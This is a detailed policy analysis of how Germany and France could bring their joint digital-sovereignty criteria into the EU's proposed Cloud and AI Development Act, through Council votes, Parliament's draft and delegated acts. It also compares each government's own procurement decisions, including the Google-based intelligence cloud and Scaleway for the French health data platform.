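With the Commission's proposal for CADA now before the Council and Parliament, Germany and France have four ways to bring their criteria into use.

| Route | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments to CADA | Council and Parliament, in talks with the Commission | Before they agree on a final text, probably in late 2027 |
| Later acts under CADA | The Commission, within limits that the law sets | After CADA enters into force, probably in 2028 |
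| Other EU laws | Council and Parliament for new laws, the Commission for measures under existing ones | Each has its own timetable |
| Voluntary use | Each authority or company | Now |

Amendments matter most, because only the law can determine who may own a provider and which authorities have to follow the levels. But some of the criteria would weaken CADA. If the Council replaced the control test at level 3 with the Franco-German criterion on headquarters, a provider with a majority-American-owned French holding company could pass. A rule that let strength in one dimension compensate for weakness in another would weaken it more.

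Other criteria would fill gaps, and the annex could cover each of the following in one sentence. It could require providers at every level to give customers a tested exit plan, count the location of core development towards the points for European added value, and extend the duty to disclose owners to level 1. Germany and France would do best to select criteria like these and leave the rest of their framework for buyers to use.

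### The votes in the Council

CADA needs a qualified majority in the Council, which depends on both the number of governments in favour and the share of the EU's population they represent. The table uses Eurostat's population figures for 1 January 2025, which the Council uses to count votes in 2026.

| | Governments | Population | Share of the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 83.6 million | 18.6% |
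| France | 1 | 68.6 million | 15.2% |
| Both | 2 | 152.2 million | 33.8% |
| Needed to adopt | 15 | 292.8 million | 65% |
| Needed to block | 4 | more than 157.6 million | more than 35% |

France and Germany need the support of 13 more governments representing about 141 million people to adopt an amendment. With Italy, Spain and Poland, they would represent 65.9% of the EU's population but still be ten governments short.

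Germany and France could block a law much more easily than they could pass one. A blocking minority needs at least four governments, and together they are only 1.2 percentage points below the population threshold, so Austria and Malta would be enough to complete it. Germany, France and Italy could not stop a text that the other 24 supported, even though they represent 47% of the population. Thirteen governments of any size can also block a law, because that leaves only 14 to vote for it, and 15 are needed. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

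The two countries can therefore more easily block a CADA they dislike than write their own criteria into it. The EU treaties also require the Council to act unanimously to adopt an amendment that the Commission opposes, except in the conciliation talks that follow a failed second reading. The Commission usually accepts whatever compromise the Parliament and the Council reach, but this rule gives it a strong position in the negotiations.

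### What the governments want

The EU's telecommunications ministers first discussed the Commission's package on 9 June 2026, eight days before the joint paper came out. Most welcomed its direction and reserved judgement on the details, according to Agence Europe's *Tech Sovereignty Package is “moving in the right direction”*. Wildberger said that Germany and France were "perfectly aligned" on technological sovereignty, but the two countries' ministers asked for rather different things at the meeting.

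Wildberger's main concern was that CADA should not add another layer of bureaucracy. He also said that "market shares are won; they cannot simply be decreed". As evidence, he cited two of Germany's largest cloud contracts, which went to European bidders (SAP with Deutsche Telekom, and Schwarz Digits) because, in his view, they were the most competitive on every criterion. Le Hénanff wanted "to go further" than the Commission on incentives in public purchasing, to guarantee a European preference. She also called for a common fund to finance "European champions".

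The two positions would conflict over the points for European added value, which the Commission suggests limiting to 15 out of 120. France would presumably want a higher limit. If Wildberger's contracts are typical, European bidders can win without any such points, and Germany has little reason to push for raising the limit. The joint paper contains no number for the two governments to defend.

Other ministers had priorities that fit some of the criteria and not others:

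- **Poland** wanted every country to apply the same standards, so that all assessments are uniform. That favours CADA's fixed levels over a framework that each buyer can weight differently.
- **Sweden** considered it essential that European data "are processed in Europe or under European law", and said that American companies were looking for ways to ensure this. Its answer to the kill switch was data portability, so that customers are not locked into one system. Sweden is thus a natural ally on substitutability and an unlikely one on headquarters.
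- **Spain** asked for a balance between market freedom and sovereignty, and said that many details remained open.
- **Cyprus** argued that staying open to the world is compatible with developing Europe's own capacities.

Substitutability therefore looks like the easiest dimension to find 13 more votes for. It protects customers of any provider, raises fewer problems under trade law than a rule on ownership, and appeals to governments that don't want to exclude American companies. Votes for a stronger European preference would be harder to find. But four statements from a first meeting are weak evidence of how countries will vote, and governments often change position once they see a draft.

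Journalists asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the package, whether a separate Franco-German approach worried her. She said it was positive that member states were working in the same direction.

Five weeks later, the German and French cabinets met at Augustusburg in Saxony. In their conclusions of 17 July, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) described the joint paper as a position "designed to actively shape the EU Tech Sovereignty Package" and announced that the two countries were "joining forces for the upcoming negotiations at EU level". The ministers agreed to cooperate on CADA, but their conclusions do not yet name any criterion, article or amendment. By contrast, they signed a joint position paper on the planned EU law on quantum technologies the same day and could refer to several joint papers on satellite frequencies.

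The same conclusions contain a German priority that could work against the criteria. Both governments want the EU to "strictly limit new unnecessary bureaucratic burdens in future legislation". Each additional criterion in CADA gives providers more to document and auditors more to check. An exit plan or a list of owners would add little work, but a verified figure for value added in Europe would add a great deal, since auditors would have to trace a service's costs through its supply chain.

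### CADA in early December 2026

CADA was at an early stage six months after the Commission presented it. Parliament's political groups were still appointing their negotiators in July. The Socialists and Democrats chose Nicola Zingaretti, who leads the delegation of Italy's Democratic Party, as Magenta reported in *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing* (2026). As a shadow rapporteur, he follows the file for his group and negotiates with the rapporteurs, the members who draft Parliament's position.

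The draft report by CADA's two co-rapporteurs carries the reference code that Parliament uses when committees share responsibility for a file. On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) summarised the draft's aim as greater European control over essential technologies and help for Europe's own tech industry. Other members can propose changes before the committees vote, and the full Parliament can then confirm or reject the result as its negotiating position.

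The Irish presidency, which chairs most Council meetings until the end of December, had drawn up two sets of amendments to various parts of CADA. Neither was public, according to *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (Cattan, 2026), an opinion article of 8 December that strongly supports the co-rapporteurs. Cattan urges the rest of Parliament not to return to the Commission's proposal or to "what the Council is seemingly trying to achieve", which suggests that the Council was heading for a less demanding text. Nobody outside the negotiations can check this until the amendments are published. Lithuania takes over the presidency in January 2027.

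Almost six months after the joint paper came out, the trilogue on CADA had not opened. These three-way negotiations begin once both the Council and Parliament have settled their positions, but Parliament had only a draft and the Council presidency was still circulating amendments. On the day the paper came out, Fermigier had written that the trilogue would open "dans les semaines qui viennent" (in the coming weeks).

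The Data Act took 16 months to go from proposal to political agreement and entered into force about six months later. If CADA moves at the same pace, the institutions would agree on it in autumn 2027, it would enter into force in spring 2028, and public buyers would have to follow it from spring 2029. CADA could easily take longer, because its sovereignty rules are more contentious. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects these rules to be a main point of dispute. France also elects a new president in April 2027, so a different French government may negotiate the hardest questions.

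### Did the joint paper come too late?

Fermigier's complaint that the paper came two weeks too late to shape the Commission's text is hard to dispute. The Commission's proposal dates from 3 June, and on 9 June Le Hénanff was still telling her colleagues that the definition would follow the next week. The two governments had set up their task force in November 2025, so they had more than six months to send the Commission at least a few agreed criteria.

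But he also mistakenly thought the trilogue was about to begin, which makes the delay look worse than it was. The paper appeared before Zingaretti's appointment, almost five months before news of the co-rapporteurs' draft, and before the Irish presidency had begun. Germany and France missed the moment when influence was easiest, but the Council's entire first round of work was still ahead.

Fermigier also hopes that the criteria will influence Articles 41 to 44 of CADA. In the Commission's final text, Article 41 deals with open source. If the two governments focused on Articles 41 to 44, they would miss most of the dimensions in their joint paper, which correspond to earlier provisions. These include Article 18 on approved third countries, Articles 29 and 30 on risk assessment and purchasing, and Article 32 on European added value.

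### What the Parliament draft has in common with the criteria

The co-rapporteurs propose several changes that overlap with the joint paper. The table compares them, using Cattan's account of the draft.

| Subject | Joint paper | Co-rapporteurs' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | "Can and should" play an important role | Authorities must justify choosing closed software; the Commission helps maintain essential open-source software |
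| Data centres | European control; competitive energy prices | Effective access to land and existing infrastructure for European companies |
| Energy and sustainability | Part of infrastructure resilience | National strategies must consider grid capacity, power demand and local water supplies |
| Assessing risk | Requirements rise with risk | More consistent risk assessments across the EU |
| Private companies | No conditions on what they buy | More obligations, closer to those of the public sector |

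The draft matches the joint paper most clearly on open source, where it is also firmer. If it became law, a ministry that wanted to renew a proprietary office suite would have to explain in writing why no open-source product would do. This is close to the "Open source first" rule that Fermigier says the joint paper lacks and that Warso and Irion recommend in their analysis for Open Future.

The two texts have little in common on energy. The German and French ministers want cheap electricity so that Europe can build more data centres. The co-rapporteurs treat electricity and water as limits on how many Europe should build, and they want local people to have a say before a government designates an area for fast permits. They also propose to weaken the Commission's "AI first" principle, under which public bodies and small companies should adopt AI broadly. Amendment 80 would have one of the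 new EU centres for promoting cloud and AI encourage AI only where it is "demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate to the needs of the user". The joint paper contains nothing similar, though its rule that requirements should fit each use follows the same reasoning.

The draft's treatment of private companies contradicts the joint paper. Under the draft, a bank or an energy company could face binding sovereignty requirements for its cloud, but Germany and France promised in June not to impose conditions on private purchasing. They would have to oppose this part of the draft or abandon that promise.

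Although the draft came after the joint paper, none of this shows that the paper influenced the co-rapporteurs, because others had asked for the same things. In early 2026, Parliament had already passed a resolution on technological sovereignty that called for an ambitious CADA. Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens voted for it, and according to Heise's *Digital liberation*, the members who supported it also wanted more open source. That majority explains the draft at least as well as the joint paper does, especially since the draft differs from the paper on private buyers.

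The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups, also supports one of the economic criteria. It recommends giving European added value "significant weight" in public purchasing and turning the 25% objective for small firms into a shared requirement. The EU institutions consult the Committee on many laws but are not bound by its opinions. It is nonetheless an ally for France outside the Council.

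### Industry and the US government

Companies' positions depend largely on where they are headquartered. The Parliament's briefing on CADA notes that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. CCIA, an American technology association whose members include Amazon and Google, called it discriminatory on the day it was published and warned of a divided market in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). The charge applies mainly to levels 3 and 4. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told journalists that only European companies can qualify for level 4 and that the CLOUD Act makes level 3 very difficult for American ones.

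CISPE, a cloud providers' association, warned on 1 July that most independent European providers cannot meet CADA's sovereignty conditions and that the law would therefore increase dependence on American technology. Lauwereys (2026), in *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, also reports the Commission's view that sovereignty depends on whether a service's technology was designed, developed and manufactured in Europe, not on the provider's nationality. This view is hard to reconcile with Virkkunen's remark about level 4.

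The results of the Commission's 2025 tender did not support a similar prediction by CISPE, but CISPE's warning is more plausible this time. The tender attracted a few large providers that had the resources to answer long questionnaires. CADA, by contrast, would apply to every small hosting company that wants to sell to a ministry, and each would have to pay for an independent audit to get beyond level 1. The co-rapporteurs seem to share the concern, since Cattan reports that their stronger audit rules are meant to avoid putting European firms at a disadvantage.

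Large telecoms companies both sell and buy cloud services, and their association takes a position in between. Connect Europe (2026) welcomes common sovereignty criteria and asks for requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate". It also wants the Commission to consider European control and the diversity of providers when it selects strategic data-centre projects. That would bring CADA closer to the joint paper's infrastructure dimension, because none of the Commission's own criteria for these projects concerns ownership. But according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*, the association is wary of the co-rapporteurs' plans for mandatory sovereignty rules for private operators of critical services. Those operators would include its members. Germany and France agree with the telecoms companies on this point. The German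 industry association Bitkom also supports the joint paper's main idea, that levels should reflect the sensitivity of each use.

The US government's position has to be inferred mostly from indirect evidence. Fermigier attributes the Commission's three retreats before 3 June partly to pressure from American diplomats. The Parliament briefing describes growing American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. On the day of the proposal, The Star's *EU targets Big Tech dependence with 'made-in-Europe' drive* (2026) said the package could raise transatlantic tensions. Virkkunen said a few days later that it "does not come as a surprise" to the EU's partners. If Washington objects formally, it will probably target levels 3 and 4. The Council would then come under pressure to relax the conditions for approved third countries, and governments that wanted to give way could cite the joint paper's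 vague passage on trusted partners.

### Changing the levels after the law is in force

Criteria that fail to win a majority now could be reconsidered later. CADA would let the Commission adjust parts of the framework without a new law, using delegated powers in Articles 16(2), 21(1) and 31(3), among others. The levels would be reviewed every 18 months. If CADA entered into force in spring 2028, the first review would be due by autumn 2029.

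The Commission writes a delegated act after consulting experts from the member states. The Council and Parliament then usually have two months to object, which they can extend by another two. An objection in Parliament needs a majority of all members, at present 361 of 720. In the Council it needs 20 governments representing 65% of the population, five more than for an ordinary law. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

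Germany and France can block the law itself with two small allies, but they would need 18 allies to block a delegated act. They would therefore have to persuade the Commission before it writes the act, the stage they missed in 2026. They would gain most from publishing a list of changes well before the first review, with wording that the Commission could copy into the annex.

Delegated acts may change only non-essential parts of a law. The Commission could probably use one to add a customer exit plan to the criteria for level 2. It could hardly use one to abolish the ban on foreign control at level 4 or extend the levels to private banks, since these are political decisions.

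Fermigier also mentions implementing acts, which the Commission would use for some other measures. Before the Commission adopts one, a committee of national officials normally votes on the draft, usually by the same qualified majority as in the Council. Germany and France would have more influence over these acts than over delegated acts, but Parliament could not veto them.

### Other laws, and use without a law

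Some criteria fit better into other laws. For instance, CADA's levels leave out hardware, while the revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act covers the security of hardware and software supply chains. The European Commission presents the two proposals as complementary. A criterion on trustworthy components would have a better chance in the Cybersecurity Act, and the revised Chips Act could support European production of some of these components. The Council and Parliament decide on both revisions.

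The Commission also intends to resume work on the EU's certification scheme for cloud services, which it can adopt by implementing act. The scheme would be a good place to define the "highest protection standards" that the two governments have asked the Commission for, such as rules on who holds encryption keys. Rules on ownership would be harder to include, because the Commission considers certification suited to technical requirements but not to broader sovereignty concerns, and member states have already argued about this for years.

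The EU could advance substitutability without a new law. On 18 November 2025, the day of the Berlin summit, the Commission opened three investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the most powerful digital platforms. Two examine whether these duties should apply to Amazon and Microsoft as cloud providers. The third examines whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market. When the Commission presented CADA, it had not placed any cloud service under the Act. If it did, the provider would have to meet obligations on fairness and open competition towards all its customers, including the private companies that the joint paper does not cover.

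Fermigier's proposal to separate contracts for software developers from contracts for installers would belong in the general public procurement rules, which the EU is also revising. CADA's levels cover only cloud services, but authorities also buy a great deal of software that they run on their own machines. Under the existing rules, authorities must already explain why they have not divided a large contract into smaller lots. A revision could require this specifically for open-source software. However, the Commission argues that general procurement law is poorly suited to detailed sovereignty criteria because dependence on foreign suppliers takes a different form in each sector.

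Public buyers can use the criteria voluntarily without new EU legislation. A city, for example, can require an exit plan, open formats and disclosure of owners in its next tender, as long as the requirements relate to the contract and respect the EU's trade commitments. If CADA takes as long as the Data Act did, voluntary use will be the only way for public buyers to apply the criteria before 2029.

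## What the two governments have done with the criteria

Germany and France seem not to have used the criteria in their own purchases, though they could have done so from the day they published them. No tender from either government is known to cite the joint paper. The ministers promised a catalogue of sovereign products and a way to assess dependencies, but neither appears to have been published by early December 2026. Meanwhile, France has tightened its purchasing rules, and the German government has defended buying American technology for some of its most sensitive data.

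### The Forum for the Future and its two tasks

The Franco-German Forum for the Future is older than the joint paper. It is based on Article 22 of the Aachen Treaty, which the two countries signed in January 2019. In August 2025 they decided to devote the forum to digital policy. According to BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026), the two digital ministries coordinate it and bring in companies, researchers and officials.

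Its first task is to compile a catalogue of "sovereign alternatives" for public buyers. The editors will have to decide whether to include services like Bleu, S3NS and Amazon's European cloud, a question the ministers avoided by setting no thresholds. This may be slowing the work, although six months is not long for a list that two governments have to agree on. A catalogue that showed how each product does on each criterion, without an overall verdict, would be easier to agree on. It would also be more useful, because a library and a hospital need different things. The catalogue will be most useful before 2029, after which CADA's public register should serve much the same purpose for cloud services, though not for software that authorities run on their own machines.

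The ministry has described the second task in two ways. In its press release of 17 June, BMDS promised a common framework for assessing Europe's critical digital dependencies. On the Forum's page, the task is a "compatible methodology for measuring the economic impact of digital dependencies on businesses", which is much narrower. Such a measure could replace the shaky €264 billion estimate, but it would not show a government which dependencies are critical, because losing a police database does harm that does not appear in any company's accounts. The word "compatible" also suggests two national methods with comparable results rather than one joint method.

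Work on the method was due to begin on 18 June at an event with both ministers and the European Network for Technological Resilience & Sovereignty. When the two cabinets met in July, they did not mention the Forum, the catalogue or the framework in their conclusions on digital policy, although the Forum is supposed to focus on carrying out such decisions.

The cabinets said more about the European Frontier AI initiative, which is meant to develop advanced AI in Europe. They wanted the entities that will run it to be set up "in the very short term", and they expected a third member state to join before the end of the summer (Franco-German Ministerial Council). They did not name the country or give a budget.

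### SAP and Mistral AI

At VivaTech, Le Hénanff also pointed to the first uses of a partnership between SAP, the German maker of business software, and the French AI company Mistral. She said they show that sovereign European AI can meet the needs of public authorities and companies. The two governments and the two companies had announced the partnership at the Berlin summit to bring AI into public administration. BMDS quotes her remark but does not describe the uses or name an authority using one. Neither government seems to have published costs, error rates or user numbers since, so outsiders cannot judge whether she is right.

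The partnership fits the criterion on headquarters, since both companies are based in the EU. It fits less well with substitutability. If an AI function for checking invoices works only inside SAP's accounting software, the authority has one more reason to stay with SAP, and European ownership does not make switching easier.

### Germany's common technology base

Deuse (2026) reported for Deutsche Welle, in *German public sector keen to end reliance on US tech*, that German authorities mostly use programs from American providers.

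The federal government's main plan for changing this is the Deutschland-Stack, a common technology base for federal, state and local authorities. It is meant to combine shared standards, cloud services and ready-made components, so that each authority does not have to buy or build its own. The governing parties promised it in their 2025 coalition agreement, a year before the joint paper.

The stack would be the best place in Germany to apply the criteria, because a single decision about a component can affect thousands of authorities. With a standard interface for payments, for example, any city could replace the payment function in its permit software without rebuilding the rest. But if an American service became a standard component, all those authorities would depend on it, so the choice of components needs stricter checks than an ordinary purchase. The German government has not said that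 it will use the joint paper for those checks.

### Google software for the intelligence services

The most disputed German decision concerns the foreign, domestic and military intelligence services. Flade and Pinkert (2026) reported on 26 October for the public broadcasters NDR and WDR that the three services want to build a common cloud, with Google playing a major part (*Deutsche Geheimdienste setzen auf Cloud-System von Google*).

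Frischholz reports in *Gemeinsame Geheimdienst-Cloud* that the intelligence services want to exchange information classified up to "Geheim" (secret) more quickly. Some documents can currently be read only on special systems in particular offices. The new cloud would use an "air-gapped" version of Google's software, with no direct connection to the internet or to Google. It would run in a data centre at BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces, and cost at least €500 million. The services had planned to start in the first quarter of 2027, but the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) still has to approve several components.

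The armed forces had already bought the same product. They want to use it to run newer SAP software for logistics and administration, according to heise's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* explains that this software needs a specific environment. The armed forces' dependence on SAP, a German supplier, thus helped make them dependent on Google, an American one. Critics including the Christian Democrat Roderich Kiesewetter and the Green Konstantin von Notz warn against relying on Google in heise's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr*, which also reports fears that Germany could be politically blackmailed.

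The domestic intelligence service says such concerns are unfounded, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman istihbarat kurumları gizli veri alışverişi için Google bulut sistemi kurmayı planlıyor*. Chancellor Merz supported the plan on 2 November at the government's annual digital summit in Berlin. The blog post *Vertrauen ist kein Update* (2026), citing heise online, reports that he considered the technology sovereign enough and said he had great trust in the services.

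The joint paper excludes national security, so the plan does not contradict it. The plan is still a useful test because few other data need as much protection.

### Binding rules and exit dates in France

France has relied on its own rules more than on the joint paper. A 2024 law requires state bodies to protect especially sensitive data in private clouds from access by non-EU authorities. Because of this law and the SecNumCloud requirement of August 2026, officials have little use for the weaker Franco-German criterion on headquarters.

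The French government set deadlines for changing its office software before the joint paper came out. In January 2026 it announced that by 2027 state services would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with Visio, a video-conferencing tool the state had developed. In April the state's digital directorate said it would move its own computers from Windows to Linux, and the government told each ministry to draw up a plan by the autumn for reducing its dependence on non-European suppliers. Schleswig-Holstein found that such a plan can take a long time to carry out.

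Other French public bodies, including the employment agency France Travail and the domestic intelligence service, still buy American technology. In December 2025 the intelligence service renewed its contract with the American data-analysis company Palantir for three years. French intelligence purchases are therefore no better an example of digital sovereignty than German ones.

### Two decisions measured against the criteria

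The French health data platform, which gives researchers access to medical records, is a good comparison for the German intelligence cloud because both hold very sensitive data. The platform chose the French provider Scaleway to replace Microsoft. The table applies the most relevant criteria to both decisions.

| Criterion | Google software for the German intelligence services | Scaleway for the French health data platform |
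|---|---|---|
| Seat of the top-holding company | United States for the software; the operator, BWI, belongs to the German state | France |
| Limits on foreign access to data | Largely met, as long as the system stays isolated | Largely met |
| Core development in the EU | Mostly not met | Largely met for the cloud software |
| Place of operational control | Germany, except for the content of updates | France |
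| Change of provider | No exit plan made public | The platform is changing provider, after years of delay |
| Reliance on EU suppliers | Not met for the software | Met for the cloud service; the chips are foreign |

The German plan does best on data protection. An American court could order Google to hand over files, but Google would have no access to them. The company could not switch the system off remotely either.

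The weak point is updates, which Google would write and the operator would install. Sven Herpig of the think tank Interface expects an approved system to meet the requirements for storing and processing data, but he doubts that an operator in Germany can judge what an update might do. He also finds it hard to say how large an update must be before the system needs a new approval. Because the system is isolated, harmful code would have no connection through which to send files out, though it could still damage the system. As with S3NS, if the US banned the supply of updates, the services would have only a limited time to replace the software.

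The BSI's approval is therefore important. The BSI has a cooperation agreement with Google to develop "secure and sovereign cloud solutions" for public authorities, according to heise's *Google and BSI work on secure cloud solutions for the public sector*. The agreement does not make the BSI's judgement unreliable, but publishing the rules for approving updates would help dispel doubts.

If the joint paper applied to intelligence services, the plan could pass, because good data protection would compensate for having an American supplier. If the paper required a minimum level for every dimension that affects security, the plan would probably fail on substitutability, at least until the services had a tested way to leave the system. Half a billion euros is a lot to spend on a system without a tested way to leave it.

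Scaleway fits the criteria much better than Microsoft. The European Commission had already placed it at SEAL-3 in its own cloud tender. But the platform also shows how hard it is to leave a hyperscaler. In November 2020 the French health minister promised to move the data away from Microsoft within two years, but choosing a successor took more than five. The decision isn't evidence that the joint paper works, because the French rules and the objections to Microsoft's cloud both predate the paper.

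### "More dependence" as a German strategy

According to Markus Beckedahl, a German digital rights campaigner and sharp critic of the government, Wildberger told the public broadcaster ARD on the eve of the digital summit that some American providers now build sovereign solutions and that no data would leak from them. In *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung*, Beckedahl (2026) takes the minister to mean the "sovereign cloud" offers of Amazon and Microsoft. He replies that the CLOUD Act also covers subsidiaries and that a customer who gets updates and licences from the United States can be cut off. He also doubts that the EU will enforce its competition rules firmly against companies whose infrastructure its own authorities use.

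Wildberger's statement is compatible with the joint paper, whose criteria are flexible enough to allow an American provider for some uses. But the statement deals mainly with access to data and barely covers lock-in or a sudden cut-off. A day later he gave a broader explanation, which the news agency dts reported in *Wildberger*. He said that sovereignty cannot mean doing everything alone, and that Europe must continue working with American companies while keeping its data safe and staying in control. For him, sovereignty means above all "Wahlfreiheit" (freedom of choice). This is close to the joint paper's idea of substitutability, but an authority has this freedom only if there is another product it can afford to switch to.

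Beckedahl argues more broadly that the government tries to become independent by becoming more dependent. In the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), he describes a pattern, starting with Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American surveillance, in which each shock leads to talk of independence, the danger seems to pass, and dependence grows again. His latest example is the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. He puts federal spending on software licences at over €700 million a year, almost €500 million of it for Microsoft, and investment in alternatives in the low tens of millions. Even €50 million would be about 7% of the licence spending.

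The two sums measure different things, because alternatives can cost less than the licences they replace, as Schleswig-Holstein's 2026 budget shows. But the comparison suggests that the federal government could afford to do much more.

Foreign investment is one of the German government's reasons for its approach. In July, the two cabinets said they would keep working with leading AI nations and so "remain an attractive destination for investments". At an investment summit in October, the German government welcomed Amazon's announcement that it would invest €16 billion in the following year. In *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, Beckedahl (2026) objects that Amazon was already spending almost that much in Germany every year. He also criticises €300 million for Nvidia graphics cards, and argues that Nvidia's investments in German start-ups tie them to its products.

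New data centres help with some of the criteria. They bring jobs and computing capacity, and Europe currently has no substitute for Nvidia's chips. But Europe does not control the infrastructure if Amazon owns it. Beckedahl is right that the government should not count such investments as progress towards sovereignty, though it can have other good reasons to welcome them.

Merz's main argument at the digital summit was about capability. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), he said that Germany is working on its own AI models, but that companies will fall behind if they don't use foreign ones until the German models are ready. This argument is convincing for AI models, because the best ones are American and a company that prepares to switch models can do so quickly.

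That argument is less convincing for a cloud that three intelligence services will build their work around, because each year of use makes it harder to leave. Speed, the other reason for the Google plan, is also a weaker argument now that the approvals are delaying the start. Beckedahl proposes that the government give every interim solution an exit date, as France does. For the intelligence cloud, that could mean a contract with a fixed end, data exports that the services test every year, and money for a European replacement. The government could still use Google's software in the meantime, and the Bundestag could check whether the arrangement was really temporary.
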